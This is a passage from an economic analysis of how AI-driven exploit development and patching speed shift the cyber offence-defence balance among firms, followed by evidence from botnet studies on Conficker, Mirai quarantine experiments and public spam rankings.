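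Murphy and Stone object that this assumes defenders invest. In the example, a firm that never installs a fix has 10 dangerous flaws when attackers find 10% of its flaws and 99 when they find 99%. Better search by both sides therefore makes patched firms safer, but it makes firms that leave systems unpatched, as Equifax did, much more exposed. In the ten-firm game, that widens the gap between p and p′ and increases the reward for patching, as in scenario A. A group benefits from this if its members respond to incentives.

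Speed may also favour defenders more than it first appears. Lohn notes that many steps in an attack already run about as fast as they can. Scans are automatic, a phishing email must wait for someone to open it, and network bandwidth limits how fast files can leave. Defenders can slow attackers by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfers, or locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alerts.

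Most recent assessments expect attackers to gain first. *AI Will Elevate Near Term Cybersecurity Risks*, which presents the findings of an expert consultation by the US National Academies, expects AI to favour attackers in the near term because it cuts the time, expertise and effort an attack takes. The advantage may move to defenders later, with investment and cooperation. The consultation itself, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the possible changes in the balance as significant and difficult to measure. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's commentary *AI in Cyber Conflict* also expects a brief advantage for attackers, then a lasting one for defenders, with the largest organisations gaining most.

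In his 2025 review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn considers it more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance than to decide which side is ahead. The four scenarios support this view, because the same technology produces all of them. Much depends on what happens after someone finds a flaw. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that defenders benefit from AI only if they also set priorities and repair systems quickly. If they keep working at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws faster than firms can install patches. A firm in that position has bought protection but still suffers many of the hits, so its p′ is high and it is in scenario C.

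An advantage that goes mainly to large organisations can still help the others. In scenario B, one firm with cheap defence was enough to get the other nine to invest, even though they still paid 90. This worked because harm from one firm could reach at most one other and the nine firms were already close to investing. If harm can reach every partner with a 20% chance each, it takes six firms with cheap defence to get the rest to invest. A firm that would have to pay more than 200, perhaps because it must replace old software before it can install any fix, stays unprotected however many others invest.

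## Estimating attack cost, exploit speed and patching speed

The four scenarios for the ten firms differ in how often attacks hit, how far harm spreads, how often protection fails and how much protection costs. Published data are relevant to all four factors, but the most striking figures come from laboratory tests. An analyst who treats those figures as records of real attacks will overestimate how much has changed.

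### What an exploit costs

Before AI could write exploits, the cost of developing them slowed attackers down. In the work-averse attacker model of Allodi and colleagues, an attacker starts with an exploit that works on N × θ machines, where N is the total number of machines and θ is the share that have the flaw. Owners install the fix at a steady rate λ, so after time t the exploit still works on N × θ × e^(−λt) machines. A new exploit would work on a new set of machines but has a large upfront cost, so the attacker keeps the old one until patching has reduced its value enough to justify that cost.

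When exploits get cheaper, attackers take up new flaws sooner. In a simplified version, a fresh exploit is worth 200,000 and owners patch half of the remaining machines every 87 days. If a new exploit costs 100,000, the attacker waits 87 days, until the old one has lost half its value. If it costs 10,000, the attacker waits about six days, until the old one has lost 5%.

Allodi and colleagues used two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec. They found that the second attack on a machine usually used the same flaw as the first, and almost never a different flaw in the same version of the same program. The study also cites an earlier finding that attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws, or 0.2%. These findings describe attackers who faced the costs that existed before AI automated attacks.

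Between April and June 2026, the security vendor Quantro measured what AI agents spend on the same work. According to *The $3 Exploit* (Callahan, 2026), the agents built working exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 publicly known flaws, with a median computing cost of $2.83 and a median time of 11 minutes. An exploit counted only if it worked on the flawed version and failed on the patched one, and if a harmless input had no effect. An outside firm, Loginsoft, checked 998 of the results. The sample favoured the agents because it consisted largely of open-source software that the testers could run in an isolated copy. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the agents spent about $4 per success.

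That figure covers only computing. A real attacker also has to find targets, get past their other defences, avoid detection and turn access into money. Still, if a usable exploit cost a thousand times as much as Quantro's, it would cost $4,000, less than the 10,000 that the mass-attack example assumed for all fixed costs after they fell tenfold.

Tests on better-defended software took longer and failed more often. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes what happened when Anthropic gave recent patches to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it had restricted to selected organisations. For 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system, the model crashed the machine in 18 cases and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It built another eight from 18 patches to the Firefox browser. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber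 capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well AI can build exploits, and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model access to vulnerable test networks and told it to attack them. The model carried out multi-stage attacks that would take professionals days.

Exploits for known flaws are also a different product from the expensive ones that governments buy. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, note that in 2024 one buyer publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit based on a flaw unknown to Apple. Such a buyer pays for secrecy and reliability as well as the flaw, so the price need not fall in line with the cost of running a model.

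Pesoli and colleagues also warn against dividing the cost of running a model by the number of flaws it reports, because somebody has to check the reports. Their cost per confirmed flaw is

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) / (number of reports × share that are genuine)

Suppose each report costs 5 to generate and 50 to check, and one in ten is genuine. Each confirmed flaw then costs 550, and would still cost 500 if generating reports were free. An attacker avoids much of this cost when a machine can do the checking, as in Quantro's test, but a defender's engineers still have to review and release each fix.

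All these figures concern F, the fixed cost in the profit condition for a mass attack, and none measures t, the cost of each further target. Before costs fell, the attack in the mass-attack example needed a success rate of 1.5% to break even. If F dropped to zero and t stayed the same, it would still need 1%. Cheaper exploits alone would therefore leave a careful population almost as safe as before.

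A fall in F matters much more to people who use unusual software. At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs only one target to cover a fixed cost of $4, compared with 5,000 in that example. So if F has fallen, attackers should start exploiting programs with few users. If they keep to popular programs, some other cost is holding them back, and the analyst should not lower the break-even success rate based on laboratory prices.

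### What attackers have done

In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* (May 2026), Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from single prompts to systems of many agents. The group had found a tool on an attacker's server that compares popular web programs before and after each patch, drafts an exploit and runs it without human help. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, adds that the server also held victims' data, so somebody had used the tool on real organisations. Two months earlier, the group had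 said that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack of this kind. One server shows that such attacks happen, but not how common they are. Google's analysts also think that, for now, tools that run without restraint leave so many traces that defenders can detect them more easily.

More frequent attacks should show up in counts of exploited flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August 2026. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the yearly rate. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly weaponizing known, high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in unknown ones.

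That number is still tiny relative to all disclosures. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, counted more than 67,000 new flaws in 2026 by late September, so attackers exploited about 0.2% of them, the same share that Allodi and colleagues cite from the years before AI. The two counts use different methods, and Google can count only the attacks that someone noticed. Even so, Quantro's agents could exploit 72% of their sample, and 89% of the flaws they exploited were missing from CISA's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. A shortage of exploits does not explain the gap between 72% and 0.2%. Attackers may already have all the working exploits they need, or the cost of using them may be what limits attacks.

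Access to strong models could be another limit. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) cites an AISI estimate that openly downloadable models trail the best ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from a gap of six to ten months. If so, they should have matched Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, between August and November. Google's November report fits that timing, though one case cannot confirm it.

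Breach datasets are larger but older. Verizon collects data on breaches from many contributors each year. In its 2026 report, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year before, and through stolen passwords in 13%, down from 22%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that stolen passwords did not rank first. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that these incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they cannot be evidence of what models of that class do.

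Accounts of Verizon's findings differ on AI's part in the rise in vulnerability exploitation. The company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), credits AI with cutting the time that attacks take from months to hours. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame organisations' failure to keep up with patching more than they blame AI. The second explanation fits the dates better. According to *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, by the blogger jcmunera, Verizon's separate analysis of how attackers use AI is based on 793 people whom Anthropic had sanctioned for misusing Claude. That sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not catch and those who use other models.

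Research on criminals themselves can fill part of this gap. The *Accepted Papers* (2026) list of the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) includes a study by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas of how cybercriminals adopt generative AI, coding assistants and agents. Such research can cover people who tried the tools and gave up, whom a count of successful attacks misses.

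### How quickly exploits and patches arrive

Time to exploit depends on which stage of exploitation is measured, as two flaws in PaperCut's print management software show. Attackers were using the flaws in late August 2026, before disclosure. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had built working exploits with language models. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations, and in one of them the intruders gained full administrative control within minutes. The date of first use matters to a bank or ministry that skilled attackers single out, but the date of the mass campaign matters more to an ordinary firm.

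Averages can mislead for the same reason. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a mean time to exploit of minus seven days from the M-Trends report by Mandiant, a security firm. This mean may not describe a typical flaw. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after disclosure and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is also minus seven days. Such averages also leave out flaws that nobody exploits.

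The disclosure date is becoming a less useful starting point for measuring exploit and patching speed. Schneier quotes an open-source maintainer who found that his AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, well before the public patch. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a firm can be at risk before there is a patch to install.

The credit-rating company Moody's published a study in October 2026 that used data from the security company Bitsight. Poireault gives the median time to patch as 87 days for flaws that attackers had exploited and 107 days for the rest. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years, so both exploit speed and patching speed may have changed since. In a survey that Murphy and Stone cite, 32% of British businesses had a policy of patching within two weeks. These businesses may patch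 faster, but some may not follow their policy.

The medians differ by only 20 days. Attackers exploit roughly one flaw in 500, so evidence of exploitation should make patching much more urgent, yet firms patched exploited flaws only about a fifth faster. Many firms may not have known in time which flaws attackers were using, and others may have patched on a fixed schedule regardless of risk. Either way, a model in which firms respond smoothly to changes in p will predict a faster reaction than the data support.

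If unpatched systems are patched at a constant rate, as in the work-averse attacker model, the median patching time determines the share still unpatched on any day. With a median of 87 days, 97% of systems are unpatched on day 4, 79% on day 30, 50% on day 87 and 24% on day 180. Moving the mass campaign from day 180 to day 4 therefore quadruples the number of exposed systems. Moving it from day 4 to day 1 adds only two percentage points, because almost nobody has patched by day 4. Speeding up attacks beyond day 4 mainly hurts firms that patch quickly. For firms with a median of five days, moving the campaign from day 4 to day 1 raises the exposed share from 57% to 87%.

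Patching rarely happens at a steady rate, so the early figures are the least certain. Some firms install updates automatically and others never install them. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which owners took more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. At a steady rate with Moody's median, reaching 90% would take about nine and a half months.

The amount of patching has grown. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and Microsoft broke its record for security updates in three successive monthly releases. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April alone, and they expect a shortage of people to review and ship fixes. The firms that install the fixes face a similar shortage. According to CPO Magazine, Verizon's report shows that average patching time had risen by almost two weeks before most of the 2026 surge.

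### From the figures to p, p′, q and c

The breach probability p and the protection cost c should cover the same kinds of breach. Patching prevents only breaches that start with a software flaw, about 31% of Verizon's total. An analyst who sets p to a firm's overall breach rate but c to its patching bill alone will therefore overstate the value of patching about threefold. Either p should count only breaches through flaws, or c should include protection against stolen passwords and deception.

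The gap between p and p′ depends on when attacks arrive. Suppose attacks on a flaw begin on day 4, and one firm patches on day 14 and another on day 87. The first firm is exposed for 10 days and the second for 83, so if attacks arrive evenly over that time, the quick firm faces about 12% of the slow firm's risk. If the slow firm's risk p is 0.2, as in scenario A, the quick firm's risk p′ is 0.024, and protection is worth up to 176, nearly twice its cost of 90.

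Now suppose that half of the slow firm's risk comes from one wave of attacks on day 4, which reaches both firms. The quick firm's p′ rises to 0.112, which is 0.1 from the wave plus 12% of the other 0.1. Protection is now worth at most 88, so no firm buys it at 90, and the group is in scenario C. The two cases differ only in the timing of the attacks.

The PaperCut campaign looks like such a wave. Greig describes another case, in which one group of attackers was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of disclosure and five more had joined by day seven. But Google and others chose these examples because they were fast. To settle the matter, an analyst needs the dates of all known attacks on a sample of flaws, including attacks months after disclosure. The breach rates of quick and slow patchers over the same year would be better still.

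Verizon's data also give a rough value for q. In its 2026 report, 48% of breaches came through third parties, such as suppliers. In the ten-firm game with p at 0.2, that share implies a q between about 0.18 and 0.26, depending on how many firms are unprotected. In Scenario B, the bad equilibrium returns only when q reaches about 0.76. Even at 0.26, protection is worth about 154 to a firm acting alone, so every firm would invest at a cost of 90. The result is the same if one compromised firm can reach many partners, because the 48% already includes all the victims it reached.

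If anything, 48% is too high for this purpose, because a third-party breach may begin with a flaw in a product that the victim bought, which the model would count as a direct hit. But the breaches come from many unrelated organisations, and a tightly connected group could have a much higher q. The weaknesses that let intruders move through suppliers also last a long time. According to figures that jcmunera quotes from Verizon's report, only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, fixing half of the problems took almost eight months.

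The cost of protection may have changed the most. If a firm's patching bill grew in line with disclosures, a baseline cost of 90 in January would have reached about 190 in August. In scenario A, protection is worth between 163 and 200, depending on how many other firms have it, so at a cost of 190 there would again be two equilibria, one where all firms invest and one where none do. The 190 figure is an upper estimate, because a few vendors account for many of the new disclosures and no firm runs all the affected software. Firms could also cut the bill by patching only the flaws attackers are likely to use, but Quantro's results suggest that AI could make the lists firms use to identify those flaws less reliable.

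### Testing for free-riding

The model also predicts that once a firm's partners have patched, the firm will patch later if the patch protects it completely, and sooner if harm can get around the patch, as in the baggage game. Patching data could refute this prediction.

With the baseline numbers, the free-riding effect is much larger than the coordination effect. Protection that blocks all harm is worth 265 to a firm when none of the other nine have it and 100 when all of them do. Protection that harm can bypass is worth 82 in the first case and 100 in the second. A study should therefore detect free-riding more easily than coordination, if both exist.

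A firm's patching times will move together with its partners' even if no firm pays attention to another, so the obvious test, comparing the two, can't show whether firms respond to each other. If everyone patches a flaw that makes the television news in about ten days and an obscure one in a hundred, firms will patch sooner when their partners do, but only because the same news reached them all. Economists call this a shared shock. Common software has the same effect, since a hosting company may update the servers of a firm and its supplier on the same night. Selection also adds to the correlation, because careful firms tend to choose careful partners.

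A better test uses many firms and many flaws:

T = a + b + β × S + error

Here T is the number of days a firm takes to patch a flaw, and S is the share of its partners that had patched by a fixed early date, such as day 14. The term a is the firm's usual speed and b is the usual speed for that flaw. A positive β means firms patch later when more of their partners have patched, which is free-riding, and a negative β means they patch sooner. The sample should include only firms that still had the flaw on that date, because a firm that had already patched cannot react to what its partners had done by then.

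The term b removes the effect of news that reached every firm, and a removes the effect of each firm's steady level of care, which leads firms to choose similar partners. To account for shared software, the analyst can limit the comparison to firms that use the same product, version and hosting company. Allodi and colleagues similarly controlled for each user's country, type of system and usual number of attacks in their attack data.

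A correlation still cannot show who reacted to whom, because a firm and its partners may influence each other. A warning may also reach only one industry, and b does not remove its effect. Both problems can be solved by finding something that changes how fast the partners patch and has no other connection with the firm. Allodi and colleagues point out that the arrival of patches often depends on vendors' release dates and companies' testing schedules, and such dates can serve this purpose. A government deadline that binds the partners but not the firm could too.

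Suppose a vendor releases a fix for one version of its program a week before the fix for another, and the firms under study use neither version. Among firms whose partners mostly run the first version, 60% of the partners have patched by day 14, compared with 30% for the other firms. If the first group of firms takes an average of 45 days to install their own patches and the second takes 42, then β is (45 − 42)/(0.6 − 0.3), or 10 days. A firm whose partners have all patched by day 14 would therefore patch ten days later than a firm none of whose partners have, which would be free-riding. This example requires the partners' patch and the firm's own patch to fix the same underlying flaw in different products, as happens when several vendors build on one library.

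The remaining biases mostly make firms look as if they move together, so a study that finds free-riding is more convincing than one that finds coordination.

Displacement can also make β negative, since firms should patch faster when others become harder targets. Displacement should occur among similar firms whether or not they are connected, while contagion works only through connections. The analyst can therefore measure a firm's response to partners and to unconnected competitors separately, and treat a response to the competitors as a sign of displacement.

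A β near zero is also ambiguous. Firms can respond only to what they can see, and a customer seldom knows whether its supplier has installed a particular fix, so the incentive to free-ride may exist without affecting anyone's behaviour. If β is zero even among firms that subscribe to outside scans of their partners, that would cast doubt on whether the game describes how firms behave.

Two lines of research come close to this design without measuring β. Moody's medians compare flaws, so they cannot show how a firm responds to its partners. A WEIS paper by Abulfaz Hajizada, Dana Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues uses data on the same firms over time to study how attacks affect security investment. This approach could test how firms respond to p, including whether they buy protection after a loss, as players do in the laboratory. To detect free-riding, it would also need data on each firm's partners,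 and attacks that hit several partners in the same month would be another shared shock. Free-riding in patching therefore remains a prediction of the model, and an analyst should work out the equilibrium both with and without it.

### Which scenario fits

| Scenario | What the data should look like | Evidence up to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A: more direct hits | More exploitation, and firms patch faster in response | Exploited flaws up by about two-thirds, but patching was getting slower in 2025 |
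| B: easier spread as well | About 69% of breaches come through another firm if none invest | 48% at most |
| C: protection fails as well | Quick patchers suffer nearly as many breaches as slow ones | Mass attacks by day 4 in some cases; no comparison of breach rates |
| D: cheaper defence | Time to patch falls | AI writes fixes in a median of 14 minutes, but patching was getting slower in 2025 |

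The measured inputs fit scenario A best. Attacks through software flaws have become more common, and the spread from firm to firm looks too weak for B. Under A, however, all firms should have invested, and instead they took longer to patch while exploitation rose. This could be because keeping up with patches costs more than it used to, or because firms reasonably believe that a two-week patching schedule no longer stops the first wave of attacks. If the reason is cost, the firms have a coordination problem, and a few of them could tip the rest into investing. If the reason is that belief, they are in scenario C, where tipping does not work.

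So far, Scenario D exists mainly in the laboratory. The 14 minutes in Quantro's study cover only writing a fix, not testing and installing it. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by the co-author of Epoch AI's review, argues that AI's ability to find flaws will favour defenders in the long run, but that slow patching will make 2026 and 2027 difficult. If that is right, an analyst working now should start from Scenario A with a higher c, then test how much the result changes if p′ is half of p.

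## Testing the model on botnet data

The owner of an infected device bears almost none of the harm a botnet causes, so botnets are the clearest test of whether people neglect protection because the harm falls on others.

Suppose, for illustration, that an unprotected camera has a 50% chance of infection each year (p). An infection costs the owner 5 in electricity and slower internet (L) and costs strangers 60. Finding the camera and changing its password takes 20 worth of the owner's time (c). Protection is worth 32.5 a year to the owner and strangers combined, but only pL = 2.5 to the owner.

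In the ten-firm baseline, five firms could tip the rest into buying protection. In the botnet data, protection is worth no more than 2.5 to an owner even if every other owner buys it, so there is no tipping set and nobody buys it. Protection can even become less valuable as other owners buy it, because a good password, like a patch against a worm, protects completely and so encourages free-riding.

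If this is right, infections should persist for years after the fix, and telling owners about them should change little. Imposing a loss on owners when their devices are infected should lead them to buy protection. If a provider cut off infected customers, and they valued the lost service at 50, protection would be worth 27.5 to each owner, and each would buy it whatever the others did.

### Where the infected machines are

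Internet providers can identify the owners of infected machines and cut their connections, but this helps only if a manageable number of providers serve most of those owners. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) tests this with data from a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody has ever used, so all the mail it receives is junk. Infected machines sent an estimated 80 to 90% of spam at the time, so an IP address that contacted the trap probably had at least one infected machine behind it. The trap recorded about 138 million IP addresses between 2005 and 2008.

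Ten providers accounted for about 30% of these addresses worldwide, and 50 providers for more than half. The next 150 added only 8 percentage points. Estimates of the total number of providers range from 4,000 to 100,000, so a government could reach half of the infected machines by dealing with a tiny fraction of the industry. Reaching half would help because botnets resemble the total-effort game. Mirai, a family of malware that infects cameras, routers and similar devices with factory-set passwords, is also concentrated in home networks. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) sorted about 90 million Mirai-infected addresses by type of network and found 88% of them at home broadband providers.

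Providers of similar size differed about a hundredfold in the number of infected machines on their networks. Even within the United States or Germany, the difference was at least tenfold. The same 34 providers were among the worst 50 in all four years. Van Eeten and his co-authors conclude that providers have considerable freedom in how they deal with infections, since firms under the same laws and in the same market had such different infection levels. But customers may account for part of the difference. Infections were more common where more people used pirated software, for example. Larger providers had slightly fewer infections per customer than smaller ones, and revenue per customer made no detectable difference.

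The evidence that national policy helped is weak. Countries in the London Action Plan, an international agreement to fight spam, had about 12% fewer infections on average, but the result changed with the statistical method.

Most providers have little reason to act, since they pay to contact customers while strangers get most of the benefit. Before the spam study, van Eeten and Bauer found a provider with more than four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. Even a 1% infection rate would mean 40,000 customers with infected machines. The provider is in much the same position as the camera's owner, except that its decision affects thousands of machines.

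### Six years of Conficker

Data on the Conficker worm test the first prediction, that infections persist after a fix is available. The worm began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, a third of machines still lacked the patch. An industry group then registered or blocked the domains that infected machines contacted for instructions. It pointed many of those domains to a sinkhole, a set of servers that records every machine that connects. The attackers lost control of most of the botnet and later abandoned it, so changes in the sinkhole's records mainly reflect how quickly owners cleaned or replaced their machines.

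In Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, the records run from February 2009 to September 2014 and cover 62 countries. Infections typically kept growing until late 2010, about two years after the patch. After the peak they fell by a steady percentage, following

bots = H × e^(−γt)

where H is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, so a typical country lost 37% of its infected machines each year and took about 77 weeks to lose half. That is six times the 87 days that firms in Moody's data took to patch half of their exploited flaws. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

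In many countries, Conficker infections declined more slowly than the use of the Windows versions it could infect. Owners of infected machines were therefore slower than others to replace or upgrade their computers, and few seem to have cleaned them.

Several governments and industry groups had set up national anti-botnet centres, which collect data on infections, pass them to providers and help customers clean up. Germany's centre, for example, ran a website with free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues compared countries with and without centres and found no visible difference in how quickly infections spread, how high they peaked or how fast they declined. A statistical test on the rate of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time.

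This result does not prove that centres do not work. Only about seven of the 62 countries had one, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Staff at the German centre said that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. Providers may also have ignored the reports because Conficker no longer did anything. That last explanation would support the model, since it means that providers did not spend money on customers' machines when they saw no benefit to themselves.

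A country's software piracy rate and a general index of its digital development together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing the software. Where updates install themselves, c is close to zero, so a private gain of 2.5 is enough to outweigh it.

Owners may also have lost more than they knew. About 15% of the addresses in the records of GameoverZeus, a later and more serious botnet, also appeared in Conficker's, though the overlap was 6% in a day-by-day comparison. A machine with one infection was evidently open to others. An analyst estimating L should therefore ask what owners believe they could lose, because an owner who has noticed nothing wrong will act as if L were zero.

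### Quarantine or an email

The main rival explanation for the Conficker record is that owners didn't know their machines were infected and would perhaps have cleaned them if told. Çetin and colleagues tested this with a European internet provider that has several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, which limited them to 41 approved sites, such as banks and sources of clean-up tools, and showed them instructions in the browser for removing the infection. It emailed the second group the same instructions and told the third nothing for 14 days.

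The table also includes 62 infected customers on the provider's business network, who received no notice and were not part of the random assignment.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

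The email made no detectable difference, while quarantine raised the share of clean customers by 18 percentage points and cut the median infection time by more than half. The groups are small, and by a rough calculation the true gain from quarantine could be anywhere from 3 to 33 points. The model predicts this direction, since the email added almost nothing to the owner's loss and quarantine cut off their internet connection.

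However, quarantine also made people read the message. All 18 quarantined customers who gave interviews remembered reading it, compared with 6 of the 16 who had received only the email. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from the penalty rather than from people reading the message. A fourth group that had to click through the notice but kept its connection would have separated the two effects.

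The high rate of recovery without any notice is harder to fit to the model, which predicts that hardly anyone acts. One reason for the recovery is that Mirai at the time was stored only in a device's working memory, so turning the device off and on removed it. About 37% of the infections in the group without notice disappeared within an hour. Business customers, who are more likely to leave devices running, recovered more slowly. Most of the recovery without notice was probably accidental, so it is weak evidence about owners' willingness to pay for protection.

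But accident does not explain why the devices stayed clean. When the researchers rebooted seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, six caught Mirai again, after an average of 2 to 47 minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, from June to October 2017, only 5 showed another infection in the following five months. Customers who had received no notice also tended to stay clean during the weeks the researchers monitored them. The researchers could not satisfactorily explain this. Setting p from laboratory reinfection speeds would therefore overstate the risk to real homes.

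Many customers solved the problem without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine ran antivirus software on a PC, which does nothing for an infected camera, but about 40% disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got the email. In these cases, the cost of protection was losing the camera rather than spending an hour on passwords.

Quarantine was expensive for the provider too. Of the 40 quarantined customers, 21 contacted the help desk, or about three for each additional customer who ended up clean. In the earlier group of 97, 18 said they could not work and 5 threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider did not quarantine its business customers or those of its cheaper brand, and few other providers use quarantine. Providers therefore face the same incentive problem as their customers, because they pay for a benefit that goes to strangers.

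The companion study *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) covers uninfected servers that attackers can use to magnify a flood of traffic. Of the quarantined customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who received only an email and just over half of those who heard nothing. Email seems to have helped more here than with Mirai. As with Mirai, many of the problems came and went on their own, which explains part of the recovery among customers who heard nothing.

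### Publishing who sends the spam

Unlike camera owners, organisations have names that customers recognise. Andrew Whinston, an economist of information systems at the University of Texas, and his colleagues have tested whether publishing how much spam an organisation sends would give it a reason to clean its machines. Heavy outgoing spam usually means that somebody else controls some of the organisation's computers.

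In the first test, which was not randomised, Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013) published monthly rankings of the worst spammers in the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey (*Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*). They compared networks there with networks in four similar countries whose rankings they kept private. Across 1,718 networks in all, publication reduced outgoing spam by about 16%. But with only four countries on each side, a police operation or a large provider's new filter in one of them could produce a difference of that size.

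A second experiment removed this problem by randomising within one country. He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume*, studied 7,919 US organisations, grouped in threes by industry and size. In each group, one organisation received no report, another received a private report with its spam volume, some of the offending addresses and its rank among its peers, and the third received a similar report and learned that anyone could look up its figures on a public website. According to Brooks, in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, the private reports had no effect over the next six months. The public reports led the top 25% of spammers to cut their volume by a third but had no effect on smaller spammers.

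This comparison separates the effect of information from the effect of incentives better than the quarantine experiment does, because both groups received almost the same report and only the publicity differed. With a private report, a firm learns that it has a problem without any increase in L, while a public report adds the risk of embarrassment. The effect appears only among the heaviest spammers, and effects found in only part of a sample are more likely to be due to chance. But the pattern is plausible, since a firm that sends only a few spam messages has little to be embarrassed about.

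A third experiment, reported in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, covered 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. In 2017, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues sent half of the firms three emails with their spam and phishing figures and a link to a public website. Outgoing spam from these firms fell significantly compared with the other half. The number of phishing sites on their servers did not fall significantly overall, but it fell by a marginally significant amount among firms that were neither internet providers nor hosting companies. No group received only private reports, so the experiment cannot show whether publicity or information caused the fall in spam.

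The phishing result is the clearest sign of the externality in the series. UBC Sauder's *Quantifying and publicizing a firms security levels leads to reduced spam* (2018) quotes co-author Gene Moo Lee, who points out that paying customers ran the phishing sites and that the sites did the hosting company no harm. Removing the sites would have cost the company revenue. The firms received the same kind of notice about spam and phishing but acted only on spam, which cost them less to address.

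Publication may also bring back tipping, because how much a ranking embarrasses a firm depends on what its peers do. Suppose that cleaning up costs a firm 20 and saves it 2.5 directly, and that being listed as a spammer costs it 25 times the share of its peers that are clean. Cleaning up then pays only if more than 70% of its peers are clean, so there are two equilibria, as in the baggage game, one where every firm cleans up and one where none does. The experiments provide some evidence of such an effect. He and colleagues found that organisations responded to their industry peers, and Tang and colleagues found that an organisation was less likely to cut its spam when the top spammer sent more. Neither finding shows that a group can tip, but both are reasons to publish rankings by industry, where firms compare themselves with competitors.

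### Counting infected machines

These studies usually count IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, but address counts are a poor measure of how many machines are infected. German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours in the Conficker years, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. If each country had 1,000 infected machines, a week of records could show about 7,000 addresses in Germany and little more than 1,000 in the Netherlands. Asghari and his co-authors therefore used the average number of addresses per hour. This misses machines that are switched off, but in a similar proportion every year, so the rate of decline is still right.

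The opposite error occurs when many customers share one address. The Conficker study left out India because address sharing was common among its providers. Van Eeten's group checked its spam data for both errors by dividing the number of messages by the number of addresses. This ratio is low when one machine uses many addresses and high when many machines share one. It was consistent with earlier measurements of how often addresses changed in different countries (a correlation of −0.88). When a provider cooperates, as in the quarantine experiment, researchers can avoid the problem by using customer records.

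A sinkhole is also limited to one botnet, and it misses infected machines behind firewalls that block their calls. When its servers fail, infections appear to vanish. The Conficker records contain several such drops, one lasting weeks, and the researchers removed the 10% of weekly counts that lay furthest from those around them. A clean-up campaign that started during one of these drops would have looked very effective even if it had done nothing.

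Spam traps detect many botnets at once, but they miss infected machines whose provider blocks port 25, which those machines use to send mail directly. Similarly, if a firm sends less spam after a public ranking, it may have cleaned its computers or merely filtered their mail. Filtering protects the firm's reputation but does not stop infected computers from joining attacks on others.

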